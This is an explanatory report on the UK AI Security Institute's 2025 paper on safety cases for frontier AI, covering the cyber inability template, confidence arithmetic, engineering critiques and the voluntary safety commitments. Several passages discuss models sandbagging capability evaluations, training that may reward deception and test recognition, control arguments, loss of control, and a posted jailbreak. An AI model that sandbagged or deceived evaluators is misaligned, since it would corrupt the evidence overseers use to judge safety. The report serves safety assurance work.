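# The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 paper "Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety"

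## What a safety case is, and where the paper came from

*Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* is a February 2025 paper by Benjamin Hilton, Marie Buhl, Tomek Korbak and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models. The institute changed its name to the AI Security Institute later that month. The authors argue that companies building frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced existing models, should write and review safety cases. A safety case is an explicit, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a stated context. Engineers have written them for reactors, oil platforms and military aircraft for decades.

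Hilton and colleagues claim less than their title might suggest. They argue that safety cases can help a developer demonstrate safety to decision-makers, and that writing and reviewing them would substantially help with many of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the voluntary promises AI companies first made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. When AISI announced its safety case research programme in August 2024, it called safety cases "an important (but not the only) part" of a developer's approach. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, the post that launched the paper, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues conceded that they could not yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. By November 2025 several leading developers referred to safety cases in their risk management frameworks, but the *International AI Safety Report 2025* still described adoption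 as limited and their suitability for general-purpose AI as contested.

### Claim, evidence and argument

In the launch post, Buhl and colleagues say that demonstrating safety requires a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. A safety case brings these together in a form that somebody else can assess. Suppose a company wants to release a new model that scored low on tests for dangerous abilities. The score is evidence, but the company still has to explain how low is low enough, and why a low score means the model will do little harm once millions of people can use it.

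An earlier paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), is stricter about the claim, which has to concern an outcome. "We tested the system with the best available techniques" doesn't qualify, because it describes a process and could be true of a dangerous system. The paper's example claim is that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million per year. The claim also needs a scope, the conditions under which it holds. In the example, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and the developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and supporting software. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer has to write a new safety case. The developer bears the burden of proof throughout, so reviewers presume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

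Most frontier developers already have a safety framework, a company-wide policy on which risks the company tracks, at what thresholds it acts, and how. The framework applies to all its frontier systems, while a safety case covers one system used in one way. For example, a company might promise in its framework to add safeguards to any model that can give serious help to an attacker, and then argue in a safety case that a particular model falls short of that threshold. Buhl and colleagues point out that, besides showing compliance with its framework, the developer must explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough to release, which means defending the framework itself. A company that chose its thresholds badly could comply fully with its framework and still have no safety case.

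### The industrial origin

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations Act that year, and operators' licences under it still require safety cases. According to guidance from ONR, the British nuclear regulator, a licensee must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and must arrange to review its safety cases periodically.

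The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to a formal safety case requirement, as *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) recounts in its review of six British industries. The requirement became law in the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992, most of which took effect in May 1993. The regulations listed what an operator had to include in the safety cases for a fixed platform's design, operation and abandonment. They also required operators to follow the safety case, so an operator could not file the document and then run the platform differently.

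The Ministry of Defence followed in 1996, when it revised its Standard 00-56 and made safety cases an essential part of buying military equipment. The 2007 issue of that standard has the definition most often cited in the AI literature. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. AISI adopted this definition for its own programme.

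Sujan and colleagues see a shift in how regulators work behind these changes. Under the older, prescriptive approach, a regulator wrote detailed technical requirements and a company claimed safety by meeting them. Critics objected that companies could comply without understanding their own risks, and that fixed rules held back industries whose technology was changing. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets goals and the company must demonstrate that it has met them. This approach is appealing for AI because developers use different safety methods and there are no settled rules for them to follow. However, the adoption of safety cases in other industries is weaker support for using them than it may appear. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

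### A worked example: arguing that a model cannot do serious harm by cyberattack

The clearest illustration of the method in AI is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, November 2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The template is an inability argument, meaning that it argues a system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. All four people who wrote the February 2025 paper were among the template's seven authors.

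The template's top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if deployed. Goemans and colleagues left a numerical risk threshold out of the claim because they judged that nobody could yet evaluate one reliably for frontier AI, and that attaching one to test results would suggest a rigour that did not exist. They left the acceptable level of risk for others to determine.

This claim is too broad to check directly, so the template divides it into one about conventional cyberattacks and one about novel ones. Nobody can test a model's skill at a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks the developer instead offers evidence that it monitors how people use the model and how threats are changing, that it will revise the safety case if something new appears, and that it can take the model offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues give two "defeaters" for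 the claim about novel attacks, their term for reasons a claim might fail despite the evidence. Harm could come faster than the monitors can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model from the market.

For conventional attacks, the developer can test the AI model, starting with risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, the AI model helps a technically minded non-expert find and exploit software vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The developer must show that this help does not raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above. The developer needs to examine only the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated capabilities, because an AI model that cannot support an easy attack is unlikely to support a hard one. This reasoning depends on having found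 the easy attacks, but governments keep some attack methods secret.

Evaluators cannot test the model on a real power grid, so they use proxy tasks. These are "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the solver can find vulnerabilities, and another tests whether the solver can exploit them. Evaluators thus replace the claim about real infrastructure with the claim that the model does not raise the non-expert's score above a predetermined threshold on either set of tasks.

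The substitution works only if the tasks resemble the real attack and the threshold marks a real difference in skill. To support this, a developer can ask experts, or test how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same tasks with only internet search. Evaluators may also have an incentive to pick tasks that the model does badly on, so the template suggests having outsiders validate the choice.

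The next step is the capability evaluation. The evaluators may let the model work alone, let it work with some human oversight, or give it to human participants and measure how much better they perform. A result below the threshold supports the claim that the model failed the tasks in that set-up. To show that the model cannot do them, the developer must also show that the evaluators drew out its full ability. The evaluators might not have tried hard enough, for example by giving the model poor prompts or no software tools. Or the model might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If the model still fails after additional training on examples of successful solutions, both explanations are less likely, and it probably lacks the skill. This evidence is not conclusive, because a hostile state may have better training examples than the evaluators do.

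The score supports the claim about the proxy tasks, which supports the claim about the non-expert attacker. That claim, with similar ones for other attackers, supports the claim about conventional attacks. Only the score is measured, and each step above it relies on a further assumption, that the test was thorough, that the tasks were representative or that the list of attackers was complete. The doubts accumulate, so a developer who is 90 per cent confident in each of five independent claims should be only about 59 per cent confident that all five are true. Goemans and colleagues treat every claim in the template as simply true or false, and leave assigning probabilities to future work.

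AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* gives a sensible reason to write a safety case even when the developer was running the same tests anyway. Anyone who cites a capability evaluation as proof of safety is already making an inability argument implicitly. Writing it out shows critics which step to attack and shows the developer where the argument will fail as models improve.

### From the first proposals to the February paper

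The immediate line of work began in March 2024 with *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which sorted the arguments a developer could make in defence of an advanced AI system into four families, including inability. The institute announced its own programme on 23 August 2024, with a focus on loss of control and plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any then existing. Two frontier developers had by then mentioned the method in their policies: Anthropic wrote of "affirmative cases" and Google DeepMind of a safety case validated by a red team. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, argued for safety cases as a tool for both company self-regulation and government regulation. The cyber template followed in November.

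Hilton, Buhl, Korbak and Irving published their paper on 5 February 2025, and AISI dates the launch post to 10 February, when the AI Action Summit opened in Paris. The timing made sense because sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks before the summit, and many would soon find it hard to apply one to an actual model. The field already had a catalogue of safety case arguments, a policy rationale and one detailed template. The new paper focused on how developers could use safety cases in their own decisions and on the research problems that still had to be solved.

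### What "scalable" means

The word "scalable" in the title refers to the capability of AI systems, not to how easily safety cases can be produced. In November 2024, AISI said it hoped safety cases could provide an approach to AI safety "that works for both current and much higher-capability systems". A safety case for a more capable system still has a claim, evidence and an argument connecting them, but their content has to change, because an argument that a model is too weak to do harm fails once the model is capable enough to do it.

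Clymer and colleagues describe how the content of safety cases might change as AI systems become more capable. Developers would rely at first on inability, the argument that a system is not capable of causing a catastrophe. For more capable systems they would turn to control, the argument that monitoring and other restrictions prevent a system from causing a catastrophe it could otherwise cause. They would then turn to trustworthiness, the argument that a system will behave well even though it is able to do great harm. For systems too complex for people to assess, they would use deference, which means relying on the judgement of AI advisers that they have reason to trust. Developers would still need some of the earlier arguments. AISI notes that a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse must still show that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

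Researchers disagree about which kinds of evidence belong at which capability level. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, read Hilton and his co-authors as implying that arguments from a company's organisation and training culture matter only for low-capability systems. They suggest instead that safety depends more on the organisation running a system as the system becomes more capable and opaque. Their objection is reasonable, since the control measures that Clymer and colleagues have in mind for stronger models need competent people to operate them.

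A format that suits future systems is also of limited use without arguments to put in it. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen candidate arguments on how soon a developer could make them, how much confidence they could give, and how well they would hold for very powerful AI. None got the top rating on all three.

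## How developers would write, review and use a safety case

Hilton and his co-authors propose that three parties handle a safety case, in a process that Buhl and colleagues describe in the launch post. A writer drafts the safety case and sends it to a red team, which looks for faults. The red team either rejects the draft with feedback or approves it and passes it to a decision-maker. The decision-maker can also reject it with feedback, or approve it and act, for example by releasing the model.

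The developer, which has the test results and knows how it built the system, usually writes the safety case. In their 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues suggest that a company could have a dedicated safety case team and an internal review team, with senior management making the decision. An outside auditor could do the review instead, and the board of directors or a regulator could make the decision. In other industries, a regulator sometimes does both.

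A red team that followed Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases, would return any draft with open doubts. Under this method, an unresolved doubt about any claim leaves that claim unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. To resolve the doubt, the developer can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument to deal with it, or assess the remaining risk and openly accept it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the cyber template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They want some reviewers from outside the company because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Another reason is that internal reviewers work for a company that may lose money when a launch slips.

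The decision-maker may be an executive with little technical background. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that such a person could approve a safety case without understanding it. They argue that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its writers understood the system, but that time pressure and AI-generated documents have made it weaker evidence of this. They propose a "personal understanding statement", in which the decision-maker argues that they understand enough to make the decision, and lists what they do not understand and whether it matters. Assessors would test whether the decision-maker can explain the safety case, reason from it, make predictions with it, challenge it and revise it. The group designed such tests for a fictional robotics company but had not yet given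 them to anyone. The proposal would add work, but approval is a weak final check if the decision-maker cannot follow the argument.

In the launch post, Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to be most useful at first for decisions inside companies. Later, developers might share them with third parties and publish them in some form, as they already do with model cards, which describe a model and its test results. Buhl and colleagues' 2024 paper helps explain this order. A company can start using safety cases in its own decisions at any time, but outside review needs expertise and staff that regulators have yet to build up. Each safety case needs its own review and may be long, technical and partly confidential. The paper suggests that regulators could begin by requiring safety cases for information only, with no power to block a release, and take on enforcement once they have experience.

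Customers also have an interest in developers sharing safety cases, because a company that builds a product on a frontier model could use the developer's safety case as part of its own. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues reported that frontier developers were not making such safety cases available.

### Three uses inside a company

The most obvious use of a safety case is to check, before release, that a new system meets the commitments in the developer's safety framework. After writing the case, the developer could send it to a third party for red-teaming.

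The second example in the launch post comes from earlier in a system's life. An engineering team is deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests about how to steal money from a bank. If the developer has kept an evolving safety case throughout development, the engineers can consult it. The training is essential if the safety case assumes the model will refuse such requests, but it matters less if the developer has good evidence that the model's instructions would not help a thief.

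In the last example, somebody posts a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, on social media after the model's release. The incident response team checks whether the safety case from the time of release covers this possibility, and decides whether the existing safeguards are enough. The answer depends on the kind of argument the developer made. In the cyber template, the developer claims that the model would not give attackers significant help with conventional attacks even without safeguards, so a jailbreak does not undermine that claim. If the developer had argued instead that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, the jailbreak would be direct evidence against the safety case.

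In each example, people use the safety case to trace what else changes when one fact changes. The response team could not tell from a folder of test results which conclusions depended on the broken safeguard. The safety case is only useful in this way if someone keeps it up to date, which takes staff time. Buhl and colleagues think that templates and shared guidance across the industry could reduce that time.

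### What the authors could not yet do

Buhl and colleagues explained in the launch post that full and correct safety cases were still out of reach because nobody yet knew how to argue robustly that a frontier system is safe. They hoped to make progress with sketches, which are best guesses at the argument for a particular system, and with templates that developers can fill in. A company could therefore run the three-step process in 2025 only with partial safety cases, and its red team would have had good reason to reject most of them as complete demonstrations of safety.

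One unsolved problem is how to word the top-level claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives two forms. An absolute claim is that a system is acceptably safe for some purpose, such as summarising documents within approved companies. A marginal claim is that the system is at least as safe as an earlier version or another comparator, for example on tests of misuse. A marginal claim is easier to test, but it gives little assurance if nobody showed that the earlier version was safe.

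A developer could instead put a number in the claim, such as a maximum yearly probability of a disaster. Barrett and colleagues point out a trade-off between the strength of a claim and confidence in the argument for it. A developer might have little confidence in an argument that a system poses no cyber risk at all, but more in an argument that the risk is below some percentage. Another option, which Feakins and colleagues recommend, is the principle in British safety regulation that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This means that the operator keeps reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They suggest it partly because, in an ordinary risk assessment, even a tiny chance of human extinction would count as an infinite risk and rule out every release. However, somebody still has to judge what cost is disproportionate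 when the possible harm is that large.

AISI also did not know which notation suits frontier AI. Engineers often draw safety cases as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation, the most common system in high-risk industries, boxes for goals branch into smaller goals and end in references to evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. The cyber template uses a different notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence directly to its claim about novel attacks, without an argument to explain why the evidence is enough. A diagram makes such gaps easy to see. But in 2024 AISI was unsure how much structure was appropriate, and expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments whatever the format.

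It is also unclear how far arguments and evaluations generalise, since a test result holds for the conditions of the test and a frontier model will meet many others. The cyber template deals with novel attacks by monitoring the model after release, but Barrett and colleagues found that monitoring may miss an attack of an unknown kind. Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk from this remaining doubt before accepting it, which is hard to do when the attack is unknown. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to cope with an attack that gets through.

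Finally, the February 2025 paper offers no solution to a problem raised in the cyber template, that low test scores may reflect weak testing or sandbagging. AISI had observed in 2024 that a failed search for problems is good evidence only if the searchers were capable and had reason to try hard. Feakins and colleagues quote a related question from the paper's end, about how far current training pipelines "incentivize deceptive behaviour". The answer affects every inability argument, because if training rewards deception, a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is much weaker evidence of safety, especially for a model capable enough to recognise the test.

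### How confident a decision-maker should be

"Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety" also lists measuring confidence as an open problem, and other researchers have worked out this problem in more detail than the others. A safety case usually ends in a flat statement, such as that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Barrett and colleagues compare this to a forecast that tomorrow will be sunny. If such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, listeners can be 95 per cent confident in this one. A decision-maker needs a similar figure for the safety case, but there is no long record of past safety cases from which to calculate it.

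Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate a level of confidence for a small part of the cyber template, the claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. For this to hold, monitoring must detect every such attack within a day, staff must revise the safety case within another five days, and the company must withdraw the model within one day after that. Each of these three claims needs good evidence and an assumption about that evidence, such as that its source is reliable. The argument also assumes that the three claims together are enough, which brings it to seven parts.

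The group assigned the seven parts invented probabilities between 60 and 90 per cent. Multiplying these gave the seven-day claim a probability of about 17 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident in the claim, the developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each part. The claim is one branch of a much larger safety case.

Greater certainty about each step does not help much if the argument is longer. Five independent claims at 90 per cent gave about 59 per cent overall, and ten at 95 per cent give almost the same:

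0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

This figure depends heavily on the claims being independent. In the seven-day example, the monitoring, the revisions and the shutdown may all rely on the same people and budget, so the claims will tend to be true together or false together. If all ten claims in the larger example stood or fell together, the developer could be 95 per cent confident in the whole, which is the maximum. At the other extreme, if no two claims could be false at the same time, the ten doubts of 5 per cent would add up to 50 per cent, leaving 50 per cent confidence. Confidence cannot fall lower than that, because the chance that at least one claim is false is never more than the sum of the separate chances. Barrett and colleagues use this sum as a cautious estimate. They list independence among its assumptions, but the minimum of 50 per cent holds without it.

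A developer may try to raise confidence in a claim by giving two arguments for it, either of which would be enough on its own. If the arguments are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance of being sound, there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one is. But if both rely on the same capability test, a flaw in the test could defeat both, so the second argument adds little.

When probabilities are multiplied, a developer who states an assumption gets a worse score than one who leaves it unstated, because each extra claim lowers the total. Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct for this by raising the figure by hand, which adds more subjective judgement. The starting probabilities are often subjective too. Barrett and colleagues estimated some of theirs using a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting and combining expert estimates, with language models in place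 of human experts. They value this approach because others can reproduce the estimates, but that does not make the estimates accurate.

Barrett and colleagues conclude, as Bloomfield and Rushby do, that the numbers are better for comparisons than as an absolute measure of confidence. For instance, a reviewer might doubt that monitoring would spot a new attack within a day, since past attacks have gone unnoticed for weeks. Another might doubt that executives would take a profitable model offline. In the group's invented figures, settling the doubt about monitoring raised confidence in the seven-day claim from 17 to 25 per cent, while settling the doubt about executives raised it only to 20. A team with limited time should therefore start with the monitoring, and it can decide this without believing the 17 per cent.

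### The objections from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues think the problem is less the arithmetic than when developers start work on the safety case. They criticise Hilton and his colleagues by name for giving little detail on safety work throughout a system's life, splitting off a separate "pretraining safety case", and implying that organisational and training culture matters only for low-capability systems.

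The charges rest on a view of safety cases from safety engineering, where people begin a safety case when they start developing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because the aircraft did not crash in tests. A developer who tests a finished AI model and finds nothing wrong has much weaker evidence that it is safe, and fewer options for changing it. For example, a developer can limit a model's knowledge of biological or chemical weapons by changing its training data, but has to choose to do this before training starts.

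Feakins and colleagues grant that the paper mentions steps during development and engages with risk assessment, but they complain that it says too little about them. This criticism is partly fair. The paper's bank example does have engineers consulting an evolving safety case during development, and AISI defined safety cases in 2024 as covering training as well as deployment. But the launch post does not explain which changes to a model would require a new draft, or how early the red team would see one, so a company could follow the three-step process and still write its first draft a week before release.

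The objection to a pretraining safety case is weaker. Feakins and colleagues fear that separate safety cases would hide how the stages of development affect one another, which could happen if reviewers approved each case in isolation. But a company has to decide whether to begin a training run before it has a model to test, and it needs some argument for that decision. The British offshore regulations of 1992 also distinguished between a platform's design, operation and abandonment. In their worked example, Feakins and colleagues divide the controls on each hazard into development, deployment and post-deployment, but keep them all under one top-level claim. Hilton and his co-authors could adopt that arrangement and keep the pretraining safety case, as long as the developer carries that case's assumptions and open doubts forward to the next stage.

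The critics' argument about culture relies on what they take the paper to imply. In 2024, when announcing research on models more advanced than any then existing, AISI wrote that it expected safety cases to include evidence about "organisation within the AI company". It seems unlikely that the institute's researchers had decided six months later that such evidence was irrelevant to advanced models. They may have meant that organisational evidence could be enough by itself only for a weak system, which is much more defensible.

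The critics' argument has a weakness too, because engineers understand aircraft far better than anyone understands frontier AI. An aircraft engineer can often say how a design decision changes the chance of a failure. Makers of cars and aircraft software also have standards that specify how much assurance each level of risk requires, and Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent. Feakins and colleagues accept that standards are lacking and that many of their field's quantitative methods may not transfer. A record of careful decisions during training is therefore weaker evidence about a language model than a similar record is about an engine. Developers should still start early, because they will find more risks while those risks are easier to remove, but they will also need better ways to tell whether the finished model is safe.

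## How safety cases would help companies keep the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

By February 2025, companies that had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments had to turn general promises into decisions about actual models. Hilton and colleagues argue that safety cases can help. In the launch post, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking a system against its developer's safety framework, but this covers only some of what the companies promised.

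### What the companies promised

The British and South Korean governments announced the Commitments at the Seoul summit, and the UK government published them on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Four more joined later, and the UK government last added names to its list on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit.

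Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks and to work towards three outcomes: managing the risks of its frontier systems effectively, being accountable for developing and deploying them safely, and being suitably open with outsiders about how it does so. Eight numbered paragraphs give the details, five of them under the first outcome. The companies also endorsed a separate list of good practices, such as protecting unreleased models from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and video, though a safety case would be of little help with the latter.

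### Risks, thresholds and safeguards

In paragraph I, the companies promise to assess risks throughout a system's life, including before release and, "as appropriate, before and during training". They should consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well its safeguards work. To write a safety case, a company has to combine these assessments in one argument about one system, rather than leave them in separate documents that nobody compares. But "as appropriate" lets each company decide whether to assess a model before training it, so the early safety work that Feakins and colleagues want remains optional.

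In Paragraph II, companies promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, to check whether a system has crossed them, and to monitor how close it is. This commitment most closely matches the use of safety cases that Buhl and colleagues describe in the launch post. A developer can argue in a safety case that a model is below a threshold, and can build in a margin. In the example from their 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues include a margin for further training, set at more than 10 per cent of the computing power used in the model's initial training.

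Choosing the threshold is harder. Companies promise to explain how they chose it, and a good safety case would include that explanation. Evidence can help a company estimate how much harm would follow from a given threshold, but it cannot settle how much harm the public should tolerate. For example, a developer might show convincingly that its model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing 1,000 deaths. Whether one in a million would also have been acceptable is a moral and political question in which the people exposed to the risk have a stake. Under the Commitments, companies set the thresholds, though "trusted actors", including governments where appropriate, should contribute to them.

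In paragraph III, companies promise to explain how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds. In a 2024 paper, Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases would allow more flexibility here. A company may not know which safeguards will be adequate for a model it has not yet built. Instead of promising specific ones, it could promise that its safeguards will be sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk, then defend that claim in a safety case once the model exists. This makes sense when safeguards change quickly. But outsiders can hold the company to very little until it writes the safety case, and to little more afterwards if they never see it.

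Under Paragraph IV, if a model reaches a threshold, the company promises to continue only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy the model at all. A safety case would make this promise harder to evade quietly, because the burden of proof is on the developer. However, the company still makes the assessment, and a safety case cannot compel anyone to stop. An executive could read the red team's objections and release the model anyway, and the Commitments contain no penalty for that. If the objections are in writing, a regulator, a court or a board member might later ask about them.

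### Investment, accountability and openness

In paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in their ability to meet the earlier commitments. Trying to write a safety case is a good way to find out what to invest in. For example, a company that cannot tell whether its evaluators drew out a model's full abilities has found a research priority, though it still has to pay for the research.

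In Paragraph VI, companies promise to follow the first five paragraphs, with internal rules, assigned responsibilities and enough resources. The process Hilton and his co-authors propose would assign three of those responsibilities, one each to a writer, a red team and a decision-maker. If a release went wrong, the company could find out whether the writer had missed the problem, the red team had let it through, or the decision-maker had knowingly accepted it.

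Under paragraph VII, companies tell the public how they are carrying out the other promises. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighs the benefit of release, but they promise to share more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments. A safety case about cyberattacks would probably have to be shared this way, since a full account of which attacks a model nearly managed could help an attacker. The company could publish a summary and send the complete version to officials. The Commitments define a home government as the government of the country where the company is headquartered, so an American company could keep this promise without showing the British government anything.

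In the last paragraph of the Commitments, companies promise only to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their risks, frameworks and compliance, so a company could keep that promise by explaining that no outsiders take part. Safety cases would make outside review more productive, because the reviewer would have a complete argument to examine, but they would not require a company to invite a reviewer.

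### How the Commitments stand now

In the February 2025 launch post, Buhl and colleagues counted more than eleven published safety frameworks. In the March 2026 version of *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve. At least eight of the twenty signatories therefore still had no published framework a year after the original deadline, the Paris summit.

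The group, from SaferAI, also scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggested improvements for each company on each criterion. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

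Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and took their standard from older industries instead of from the Commitments. These figures therefore do not mean that the typical company keeps 18 per cent of its promises. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51 per cent, so a competitor has already promised much of what the median company leaves out.

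The room for improvement varies between the four areas that the group scored:

| Area | Median score | Score from matching the best company on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and other treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

Safety cases would contribute most in the last row. Stelling and colleagues want each company to state how much risk it will accept and to pair measures of danger with measures of protection. If a model's hacking ability reaches a certain level, for example, its safeguards must reach a matching level. The company should also justify the pairing by showing that safeguards of that strength keep the remaining risk within what it accepts. A developer has to supply this justification in a safety case. Companies cannot copy it from a competitor, because even the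 best scores in this area are low. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the necessary methods may still be under development, which is a reason to fund the research that Hilton and his co-authors call for.

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk they accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Writing a top-level claim would at least make companies address how much risk they accept, but their answers might not be useful. The cyber template's top-level claim, for example, is that a model poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk, which would be just as vague if a reviewer let a company leave that word undefined.

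Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could lower standards across the industry. A safety case could reproduce this problem if its top-level claim were only that a model is as safe as a rival's. The group also found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification. Safety cases could help with this, because a developer that must defend its thresholds in each safety case would have to explain why a weaker threshold is still safe enough.

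Safety cases would help less with dangers that nobody has identified. Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks. A red team can challenge the assumption that a safety case covers every important risk, but someone still has to look for the missing ones. A safety case also cannot supply missing safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly offered research directions as their protection against loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. A company in that position could still argue that its model is too weak to escape control. Once that stopped being true, the company would have no argument left, and an honest safety case would show this.

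Safety cases would not fix the gaps in companies' governance. Only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. A company could fill both roles without writing safety cases, and one that did write them could still have them reviewed by staff who answer to the executive in charge of the launch.

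Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account. They blame phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has broken a commitment. The Commitments set a precedent for this language by using "as appropriate" several times.

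This vagueness matters more now that some of the promises have legal force. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating them. The fines give companies a reason to promise less, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A safety case could record how a company applied its framework to a given model, which would help a regulator judge whether the company had violated it.

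### What governments could do

The launch post does not propose regulation, but Buhl and colleagues' 2024 paper recommends that governments carry out or support research on safety cases, help build up a supply of independent reviewers, and encourage companies to produce and share safety cases. It also recommends that governments consider using safety cases to check compliance with any future regulation.

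Checking compliance in this way would let developers choose their own methods, as goal-based regulation does in other industries, but the regulator would still have to recognise a bad argument. Buhl and colleagues cite critics in other industries who say that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and review well. Independent reviewers are therefore the most urgent item on the list, since safety cases would give a government little assurance if nobody could assess them.

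Britain has done a lot of research but has stopped short of compulsion. On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that AI progress had outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. It offered to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

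The institute could not impose requirements on companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. This dependence gives it a reason to be cautious about public demands. The lack of legal power also limits what the institute could do with a safety case, since a reviewer who cannot test the model has to take the developer's evidence largely on trust.

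*Guardrails for growth*, a report published on 18 November 2026 by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. They include a lack of proof of safety before release, of independent verification of companies' safety claims, and of powers to obtain access to models or halt their deployment. The committee concludes that Britain may need several measures together, including targeted legislation, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention on AI safety.

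The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when a company and the public authorities disagree about whether a model is safe. The summary of the committee's report does not mention safety cases, but a safety case is an obvious way to provide evidence before release that others can verify. The committee's other proposals would supply much of what the method lacks. It wants government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, so companies would no longer choose their own thresholds. A power to halt deployment would let officials act on a safety case they found unconvincing.

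The government has accepted some of the committee's thinking but has resisted new legal requirements. The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, announced principles for AI safety on 30 November. Byrne, who chaired the committee, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that its report had already set out many of them. A week later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected compulsory outside testing before release, according to EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026). He argued that Britain depends on the most advanced American systems and should avoid rules that make them harder to obtain. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026) also reports his warning that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models.

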